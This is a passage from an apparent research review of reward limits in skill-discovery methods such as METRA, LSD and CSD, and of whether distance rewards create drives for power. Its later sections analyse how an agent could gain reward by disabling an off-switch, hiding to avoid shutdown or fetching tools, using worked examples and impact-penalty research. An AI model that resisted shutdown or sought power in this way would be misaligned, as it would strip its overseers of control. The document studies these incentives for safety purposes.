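The two kinds of limit are easy to compare in a corridor where the agent starts in the middle cell and can move one cell per step. The command is +1 for right or −1 for left, and the encoder outputs the cell's number, counted from the middle. This encoder satisfies both LSD's and METRA's constraints, and no other encoder that does so allows a higher total reward.

| Cells in the corridor | Steps in the episode | Best total reward | Best total with a discount factor of 0.99 |
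|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 200 | 50 | 39.5 |
| 1,001 | 200 | 200 | 86.6 |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | 500 | 99.3 |

In the short corridor, the agent reaches the wall after 50 steps and can earn nothing more during the other 150. In a corridor of 1,001 cells, the wall is 500 cells away, and the episode ends before the agent gets there. If the episode is also lengthened to 1,000 steps, the agent again reaches the wall before the episode ends.

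In all three cases, the agent always prefers more distance, because the 50th cell adds as much reward as the first. But once it reaches the wall, its reward doesn't depend on what it does next, as long as it ends the episode there. It would also earn 50 if it waited for 150 steps at the start and then walked to the wall.

### What discounting changes

In practice, the learning algorithm multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. If each step can earn at most 1, the total can't exceed

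1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The METRA experiments used γ = 0.99, so the discounted total cannot exceed 100 for a command of length 1, even in an endless corridor. Walking 50 cells earns (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01, or about 39.5. For LSD, the limit is 100 times ‖z‖L, because the reward per step is at most ‖z‖L.

The choice of γ varies between experiments. For manipulation, Park and colleagues used 0.95 with LSD, so the total can't exceed 20 times the largest possible reward for one step. The later CSD experiments used 0.98, which raises the limit to 50 times that reward.

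Zheng and colleagues write METRA's policy objective as a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that add up to 1. In that form, the objective can't exceed 1, and the walk down the short corridor scores 0.395. Rescaling the objective so that its limit is 100 instead of 1 wouldn't change the agent's preferences.

Discounting limits the total reward, but the agent still gains by going farther. In the longest run in the table, the 500th cell still adds about 0.007. If the corridor were long enough for the agent to keep walking for all 1,000 steps, the second 500 cells together would add less than 0.7. The agent would still prefer to walk them, but a small penalty or competing reward could change that.

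Discounting also penalizes delay. An agent that stands still for 150 steps and then walks to the wall earns only 8.7, compared with 39.5 if it leaves at once.

### Going out and coming back

Without discounting, a round trip earns nothing because the displacement rewards cancel. In the short corridor, the agent earns 50 on the way to the wall and loses 50 on the way back.

The cancellation is no longer exact with discounting, because the losses come later than the gains. Let x_t be the agent's latent progress in the commanded direction after t steps, starting from zero and multiplied by the length of the command. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

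(1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + … + γ^(T−2) x_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1) x_T

With γ = 0.99, this is the same as receiving a reward of 1% of the current progress at each step, plus a reward at the end for the final position. Both rewards are discounted, so they count for less the later they come. The agent therefore does best by getting far away quickly and staying there.

In the short corridor, one round trip of 100 steps earns 15.6, and two round trips earn 21.3. Walking straight to the wall and staying there earns 39.5. No other path can earn more, because this one keeps the agent at least as far out at every step as any other path would. Multiplying each step by a score, as FoG does, removes this guarantee, so loops can earn more than staying at the wall.

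### CSD's average and its exceptions

CSD divides each coordinate's squared prediction error by its predicted variance. If the model fits well, the average squared error equals the variance, so each coordinate adds 1 on average to the distance for a step. That distance therefore averages n, the number of state coordinates, however the agent moves. For Ant, which has 29 coordinates, the distances in a 200-step episode total 5,800 on average.

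For a command of length 1, the average total reward is at most this sum. The average will usually be much lower, because much of the distance comes from back-and-forth movements that cancel out. The pseudometric theorem implies that chains of easy steps lower the limit further.

A single step can count for far more than the average. Suppose that in every cell the corridor agent moves left in one step out of 200, moves right equally often, and otherwise stands still. The variance is 0.01, so moving one cell counts as a distance of 100. The other 99% of steps count as zero, so the average is 1, as expected for a state with one coordinate. Walking 50 cells to the wall could then earn up to 5,000. If the agent instead moves at every step, still equally often in each direction, the variance is 1 and the same walk can earn at most 50.

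The possible reward is therefore highest while the agent hardly moves, and falls as movement becomes common. Even at its highest it is finite, because no value in a set of N measurements can lie more than √(N−1) standard deviations from their mean. If the model has seen N steps from a state, one coordinate can contribute at most N − 1 to the distance of any of those steps, so the limit rises as the model sees more steps from that state.

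The actual CSD program also divides the variances at each state by their geometric mean G, so the average distance is nG instead of n. In a corridor with only one coordinate, this division would cancel the effect of rarity entirely. In the earlier example, the standard deviations early in training were 4 centimetres for the arm and 0.5 centimetres for the object, which gives G = 2 and an average distance of 4. After the agent learned to push the object, the object's standard deviation rose to 2 centimetres, so G rose to 8 and the average distance to 16.

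Learning to move the object therefore increased the total distance available, even though each push added less. CSD's target changes in this way throughout training, as it did in the kitchen runs.

### When the target is a set distance

Norm matching, the reward used by Atanassov and colleagues, is at most 1 per step, so the total over a 300-step episode is at most 300. METRA's reward is also at most 1 per step for a command of length 1, but the two methods differ in which behaviour receives the most reward.

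The table compares METRA with the ETH team's version of norm matching for a command of length 0.5 and a 200-step episode, assuming every latent step points in the commanded direction.

| Length of each latent step | METRA's total | Norm-matching total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 57 |

METRA gives the longest steps twice the reward it gives steps of the requested length. With norm matching, moving farther increases the reward only up to the requested length, and steps that are too long get the same reward as standing still. A longer episode raises the total reward without increasing the incentive to move faster.

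The limit on the reward also doesn't determine whether an agent moves. An agent trained with DIAYN on 20 equally likely skills can earn up to log 20, or about 3, per step. Over 200 steps that comes to about 600, three times METRA's limit for Ant. The agent can earn nearly all of it by holding a different pose for each skill.

Atanassov and colleagues tested a closer match to METRA on the ANYmal robot. They used only the skill-discovery part of ASE, a method that normally learns skills from recorded motion, and left out the recordings. Like METRA's reward, ASE's is a dot product between a command and an encoding of a step. The encoding always has length 1, so the highest reward per step is the same as METRA's. With two-dimensional commands, however, the robot trained with ASE only changed its joint positions and didn't travel. They attribute ASE's weaker coverage to the lack of both an incentive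 to make latent movements longer and a constraint that ties those movements to real changes in state.

METRA's reward for travelling as far as possible can also overwhelm a second reward that has a target. When Park and colleagues separately trained METRA's encoder and their own encoder for periodic movement and added the two rewards, all the skills collapsed into one movement with a short period. They attribute this to METRA strongly favouring the shortest possible period. Giving each encoder the other method's command as an extra input prevented the collapse.

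### Coordinates that run out

METRA's limit also explains why it makes little use of coordinates that have a small range. If a robot can crouch fully in 5 steps, METRA can give a total reward of at most 5 for crouching, and none for staying down. DIAYN can reward every step the robot spends in a recognizable crouch.

The ETH team's results fit this account. The team trained skills for a robot's position and for its heading rate (how fast it turned), and measured how widely each varied across skills. The table shows averages over five runs, with a separate set of commands for each factor.

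| Method used for both factors | Variety in position | Variety in heading rate |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | 8.84 | 0.27 |
| DIAYN | 1.36 | 1.81 |

METRA's skills varied more than six times as much in position as DIAYN's, while DIAYN's varied almost seven times as much in heading rate as METRA's. Both versions also included a reward for stable posture and penalties for strain on the joints, so these differences aren't due to the skill rewards alone.

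### From one episode to the next

The standard versions of LSD, CSD and METRA count displacement only from the start of the current episode, so distance covered in earlier episodes earns nothing more. If an agent in the corridor reaches the right-hand wall in one episode and starts the next in the middle again, its only advantage is that it has learned how to walk.

The policy keeps its skills from one episode to the next, and the encoder and CSD's prediction model keep changing, so the policy's target can change over thousands of episodes. The ETH team also made the ground rougher as coverage improved. But the reward formula gives the robot no reward in one episode for preparing for the next.

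A policy that has learned to move in a commanded direction may continue past the length of its training episodes if nobody stops it. On PointEnv, LSD's agent kept going long past the 10 steps of a training episode.

If the command changes during an episode, the size of the corridor no longer limits the total reward, though the number of steps still does. Suppose the agent in the short corridor receives the command +1 for 50 steps, −1 for the next 100, and +1 for the last 50. It earns 50 by walking to the right-hand wall, 100 by crossing to the left-hand wall, and 50 by returning to the middle. The total is 200, four times what it could earn under a single command, although the agent ends where it began. The ETH team draws new commands within episodes, so this applies to the part of its training that uses METRA's reward.

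### The methods compared

The limits in the table are derived assuming that the agent follows one command throughout an episode and that rewards are not discounted. T is the number of steps and n is the number of state coordinates. The last column describes what the agents did in experiments.

| Method | What counts as distance | Limit on the total reward | What raises the limit | Observed behaviour |
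|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Nothing | T log N for N equally likely skills | More skills or longer episodes | Often held different poses on the spot |
| LSD | Change in the state's coordinates | ‖z‖ times the change from first to last state | More room, time or speed, or smaller units | Ant ran far, but the Fetch arm ignored the object |
| CSD | How unusual a step is under the current policy | On average nT for a command of length 1, times a scale factor; rare steps can count for much more | Rare changes, longer episodes or more coordinates | Moved objects and went on to new ones in the kitchen |
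| METRA | Time steps between states | ‖z‖ times the smaller of T and the farthest temporal distance, if the constraint holds exactly | Longer episodes, if there is room to travel | Robots travelled using only camera images, but Cheetah often flipped over |
| CSF | No explicit distance, but a penalty on long latent steps | No strict limit | A weaker penalty or longer episodes | Covered about as much ground as METRA on most tasks |
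| Norm matching | Change in coordinates or time steps | T, earned by matching the target | Longer episodes | Walked at a range of speeds and stopped at goals |
| FoG | Time steps, with each step's reward multiplied by a score | ‖z‖T if each latent step is at most 1, even for some loops | Longer episodes | Cheetah flipped less often, but Quadruped barely travelled when bad states earned nothing |

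## Whether rewarding distance produces a drive for control

A drive for control is a tendency to seek states from which an agent can do more, such as places with more exits, or states in which it holds a useful tool or nobody can switch it off. Researchers have two formal measures of this, empowerment and POWER. The displacement reward tracks neither, since an agent can earn the most reward by walking into a dead end. Training on distance could still teach an agent to acquire things that help it travel, and it widens the range of things the agent can do.

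### Empowerment and the dead end

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the greatest amount of information an agent could send from its actuators to its sensors through the environment. For n steps starting in state s, and with full view of the state, this is

E_n(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_n) of I(A₁, …, A_n; S_n)

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences, so the value depends on what the agent could do from s rather than what it tends to do. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a utility that might guide an organism when it has no more specific drive. In their examples, sugar lets a bacterium move to more places, and money gives a person more options.

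If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. *Empowerment* (2013) illustrates this with a 10 × 10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

The same count applies to the 101-cell corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and can move left, right or stay still. The table shows an agent walking to the right-hand wall under the command +1.

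| Cells left before the wall | Cells reachable in 3 steps | Empowerment (bits) | Displacement reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (start) | 7 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.8 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.6 | 48 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 49 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 50 |

The displacement reward is highest in the cell where empowerment is lowest. An agent that maximized three-step empowerment would avoid the last three cells at either end and have no preference among the rest. With a 50-step horizon, it would prefer the middle cell to the wall, because it can reach all 101 cells from the middle (6.7 bits) but only 51 from the wall (5.7 bits).

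### Having options and using them

Skill-learning papers often call their own objective "empowerment", which can make that objective and empowerment itself look more alike than they are. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities. Potential empowerment is the maximum that Klyubin and colleagues defined, restated for skills instead of fixed action sequences. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular set of skills achieves from a given starting state.

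They illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment goes to the top, where it can choose among many trails. Skills that maximize effective empowerment each take a different trail down. Ji and colleagues class mutual-information skill learning as maximizing effective empowerment, and prove that the best skills from any starting state all end at the edge of what the agent can reach, as measured by the KL divergence between distributions over states. Skills from LSD or METRA would do something similar in the corridor, with one going to each wall, and the agent would give up the options it had in the starting cell.

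In another experiment, a grid contained a key that opened extra regions. The policy that maximized potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the centre of the room. A distance reward would make the key worth fetching only if the key let the agent get farther in the commanded direction, and the agent would then continue to the far end.

Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment sets a minimum on an agent's average later performance when it picks the best of its skills for a randomly drawn reward function. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds because a state can offer any number of distinguishable skills whose outcomes all lie within a tiny region. Its empowerment can then grow without limit, while the choice of skill makes almost no difference to a smoothly varying reward. DIAYN's robots did something similar when they held slightly different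 poses. An agent could therefore also maximize empowerment through small, precise differences, without acquiring anything. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many variables.

### Power as the average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R and define

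POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s under R, and E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of the reward for a single step.

Suppose the program draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state the agent can only stay where it is, so POWER is the average of one draw, or 1/2. If the agent can move immediately to either of two states and stay there, it can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1).

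The corridor's dead end lowers POWER less than it lowers empowerment. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The agent can choose among three cells in the middle, where POWER is about 3/4, but only two at the wall, where it is about 2/3. If γ is close to 1, the agent has time to walk to the best of the 101 cells from anywhere, so POWER is about 0.99 everywhere. Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ.

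The difference is much larger if the last cell is a pit that the agent can't climb out of. POWER there is 1/2 and empowerment is zero, but the displacement reward still gives the agent its fiftieth unit for jumping in.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Turner and colleagues, proves results about most reward functions, not about what any particular one favours. Take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values to different states. If the environment has certain symmetries, then for at least half of these versions it is optimal to choose the action that keeps more options open. When agents maximize average reward over an endless future, most versions also favour avoiding terminal states, including shutdown. A policy that maximizes displacement is optimal for one particular reward, which favours a particular extreme of the latent space even if there is a pit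 there.

Even for randomly drawn rewards, seeking POWER isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

They also criticize empowerment for depending only on where the agent ends up. Two environments can offer the same endpoints even though the agent has more control over the path in one of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a later measure of how much control people have. When outcomes are certain, this measure counts whole trajectories instead of endpoints. In the corridor, there are 27 three-step paths from the middle and 13 from the dead end, so the dead end still scores lower.

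### Measures that penalize impact

Some safety methods penalize changes that a displacement reward can encourage. An impact measure compares the state after an action with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and subtracts a penalty from the task reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base their penalty on how many states the agent can still reach:

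d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s'_t; x) − R(s_t; x), 0)

The baseline is s'_t, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability relative to the baseline, multiplied by a constant β. Suppose R is 1 if x is reachable and 0 otherwise. Walking along the corridor then brings no penalty, because the agent can always walk back. Jumping into the pit adds one unit of displacement but puts 100 of the 101 cells out of reach, for a penalty of 0.99β. If β is above 1.01, the agent does best by stopping at the edge, with a reward of 49.

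Krakovna and colleagues test such penalties in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more. CSD's distance doesn't depend on whether the agent can recover the box, so it would allow the same latent displacement for both pushes if they were equally unusual.

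Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with attainable rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, pick a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N and define

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where Q_i is the best total the agent could achieve under R_i after taking an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. They describe this as penalizing distance travelled in a space whose coordinates are these attainable totals. METRA rewards distance in a learned space, while AUP charges for it. The coordinates differ, however. Crossing an empty floor takes many time steps, so METRA counts it as a long way, but it barely changes what a patient agent could go on to achieve. With a low discount factor, AUP did penalize ordinary movement heavily.

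AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses so that the penalty covers avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides to avoid being switched off can achieve more than it could after a shutdown, so a penalty for losses alone would miss the hiding. Delayed effects are harder to detect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The simplest version of AUP failed the corresponding test. The proposed remedy is to simulate several steps ahead with and without the action.

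*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

An impact penalty can also be part of skill discovery. Colaço Carr and colleagues, who gave LSD a separate encoder for each state variable, define side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between the skill's first and last states. When a later task specified only some of the variables, their skills left the others alone without any change to the task reward. But this definition uses the starting state as the baseline, which can go wrong when other things are changing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state takes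 the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

### Reasons to expect acquisitive behaviour

Skill discovery increases what an agent can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Turner and colleagues make this precise with a version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy for every goal. In their example, the agent could in principle reach five final states, but two of them require finding a single action among an astronomical number. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2. It averages 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. By this measure, a robot that has learned to walk in every direction has gained power, even if its training didn't reward power itself.

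CSD also directs the agent towards external objects. Empowerment would do the same, because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent's empowerment jumps when an object it can manipulate comes within its horizon. But CSD rewards the agent for moving the object, and rewards it less as such movements become common. An agent that seeks empowerment would value being next to a movable object even if it never touched it.

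Another argument is that rewarding distance can make a tool worth fetching even though the reward formula doesn't mention it. Suppose an LSD agent walks one unit per step on an open floor, and a scooter five units to the west would double its speed. If commanded to go east, the agent can walk five steps west to fetch the scooter, then ride east at two units per step. In a 200-step episode it ends 385 units east of the start, compared with 200 on foot. If commanded to go west, it ends 395 units west. The scooter is therefore worth fetching whichever way the agent has to go.

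The size of the reward's limit affects what the agent learns here. For the eastward command, fetching the scooter increases the total reward only in episodes of more than 15 steps. If the room's walls are 50 units away, a 200-step episode gives the agent ample time to reach the wall on foot, so the scooter adds nothing unless rewards are discounted. Tools are more valuable in longer episodes and larger worlds.

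Avoiding shutdown can increase the agent's reward for the same reason. If an operator would switch the agent off after 20 steps of a 50-step walk, the agent earns 20. If it could use two steps to disable the switch and then finish the walk, it would earn 50. Once it has reached the wall, shutdown doesn't reduce its reward, because standing still earns nothing more.

These incentives follow from the formula. The robots in the LSD, CSD and METRA experiments had no access to a vehicle or an off-switch, so the experiments don't show whether training would produce such strategies. An agent would have to come across the scooter by chance and learn to ride it before the reward could reinforce fetching it.

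### Reasons to doubt it

Commands set the agent's direction, and they average to zero, so an agent that ignores them earns nothing on average. A robot that always headed for the same charging station would gain as much under some commands as it lost under others. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a fixed preference for any place or possession. It can still reinforce getting the scooter, because the agent uses the scooter differently under each command. A distance reward can thus support acquiring tools for travel, but not a fixed preference for having them.

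The agent also earns nothing for options it doesn't use. If the encoder represents only position, an agent that ends an episode at the wall with a scooter earns the same as one that ends there without it, and a second scooter would add nothing to the reward. The agent has no reason to build up resources for later episodes, because it loses them when the environment resets.

Zheng and colleagues describe reusing the trained skill policy for later tasks. The policy usually stays fixed while the task determines the commands it receives. If the combined system hoards resources or resists shutdown, the incentive comes from the task reward, and the skills determine how well it can do either.

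The arguments about ability have better support than those for an acquired motive, because many experiments show trained skills helping a second network solve tasks. The arguments for a motive depend on tools that help within a single episode.

### Why a training reward need not become a goal

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* follows the common reinforcement learning convention that the reward defines the agent's goal. In that sense, an agent trained with METRA has the goal of travelling far. The convention describes what training optimizes but does not specify what the trained network computes.

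The policy network never receives the reward as an input. The training program uses the reward only to adjust the network's weights, so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. After training, the policy works the same way even if the program stops calculating the reward.

Very different networks could earn the same reward if they produce the same steps in the training environment. One might contain a set of walking movements, each triggered by a range of commands. Another might predict how far each possible action would move the robot and choose the one with the greatest distance. Only the second represents distance as something to pursue, and the reward can't favour it over the first.

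The two networks would behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. If the floor were a conveyor belt that carried the robot backwards faster than it could walk, the first network would keep walking, while the second might look for a way off the belt.

The limited evidence fits learned movements better than flexible pursuit of distance. In the GenDa tests, METRA's Quadruped almost always failed to reach its goals from random starting points. This isn't decisive, because a network that pursued distance could also have failed if it didn't know how to move from unfamiliar positions. The ETH Zurich team's robots that ignored new commands persisted in their first skill rather than in a preference for distance.

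The main experiments on LSD, CSD and METRA measure how far robots travel and how useful their skills are for a task. They don't test whether a preference for distance outlasts the training reward. A test could offer a near goal and a far goal with equal task rewards, let a second network choose the commands, and check whether the robot travels farther than the task requires. Coverage figures can't show this, because the robot in those runs is following commands to travel.

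### Agents that keep learning skills during a task

The separation between skill training and task use isn't universal. Wayfarer, the Atari agent that *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* introduces, trains three networks at once from a single stream of experience. A representation network learns features that change slowly over time. A skill network learns two skills for each feature u_i, one rewarded for raising its value and the other for lowering it:

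r = u_i(x_{t+n}) − u_i(x_t), or the negative of this

where x is an observation. Like the displacement reward, this is a difference that adds up over successive steps. The main network chooses between single actions and skills, and learns only from the game's reward. A chosen skill runs until it ends, which happens with a fixed probability at each step.

Since the skill reward stays active while the agent plays, Wayfarer comes closer than METRA to an agent that keeps seeking distant states. But the main network is rewarded for reaching them only when the game rewards it. The agent seemed to favour skills at the frontier of what it had explored and single actions in familiar areas, so it relied less on distance-seeking behaviour where it had learned what to do. On ten difficult games, Wayfarer achieved the best results among agents trained on a single stream of experience, and it gained most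 where long exploration matters, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Wayfarer also links distance to control. Its representation network learns to predict the agent's actions from pairs of observations, which encourages the network to keep only what the agent can influence. Otherwise, a skill could earn reward by waiting for a countdown timer to run down, because the timer changes slowly and steadily.

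In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) show that mutual-information skill learning can produce a similar filter without a separate prediction task. They prove that the learned representations ignore features that don't matter for control, under assumptions including that the discriminator identifies skills as accurately as possible. They also report that using these representations greatly improved later performance when observations were very noisy.

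Their analysis encodes starting states and outcomes differently. In one example, an agent stands beside a door that is randomly either locked or open. The two states are equivalent as outcomes because the agent reaches both by the same actions, but they differ as starting states because the open door gives the agent far more control over what happens next. METRA uses one encoder for both purposes, and its reward for the step that brings the agent to the door can be the same whether the door is locked or open. The agent earns more when the door is open only if it goes through and continues in the commanded direction.

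Bastankhah and colleagues use "empowerment" and "mutual information skill learning" interchangeably and cite LSD and METRA among the methods for it. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the trained skills maximize effective empowerment. The results therefore describe agents that learn to produce many distinct outcomes from a given starting point, but don't show that these agents seek starting points with more options.

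### Language agents

A search found no language models trained with a displacement reward. The closest method was in *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts contrastive successor features. It adds a strategy number z to the prompt and trains the model to answer differently for each number, so that several attempts at a problem are less likely to fail in the same way.

Their main method keeps the mutual information and drops the displacement. For each token y_t of an answer to prompt x, the model earns

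log p(y_t | x, z, earlier tokens) − log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

The second probability is an equally weighted average over all N strategies. The reward for a token is therefore at most log N, and it gets close to that only if the other strategies would almost never produce the token. Training also rewards correct answers and penalizes straying from the original model. The formula measures how distinctive an answer is, not how far it goes, so it is closer to DIAYN's reward than to METRA's. As with DIAYN, a longer episode (here, a longer answer) can collect more reward.

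On school mathematics problems, the method raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts by about 3 percentage points for two of the three models. It lowered the score of the third, which had already been trained for reasoning.

Other language agents use skills that people supply. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, wrote a library of 78 programs for tasks in the dungeon game NetHack, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and let language models choose among them. Without further training, 14 models progressed nearly three times as far on average with the skills as with single key presses, at 14% of the cost per game. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without them. When two smaller models were trained with reinforcement learning, their dungeon depth increased 7.2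 times as much with the skills as without them.

These results support the argument that a larger repertoire of skills extends what an agent can reach. They can't show whether learning skills by distance creates a drive, because the skills are fixed programs that no reward has shaped. The models were trained with the change in game score as the reward. NetHack's score counts collected gold, so this training directly rewarded acquiring something, which the displacement reward does not do.
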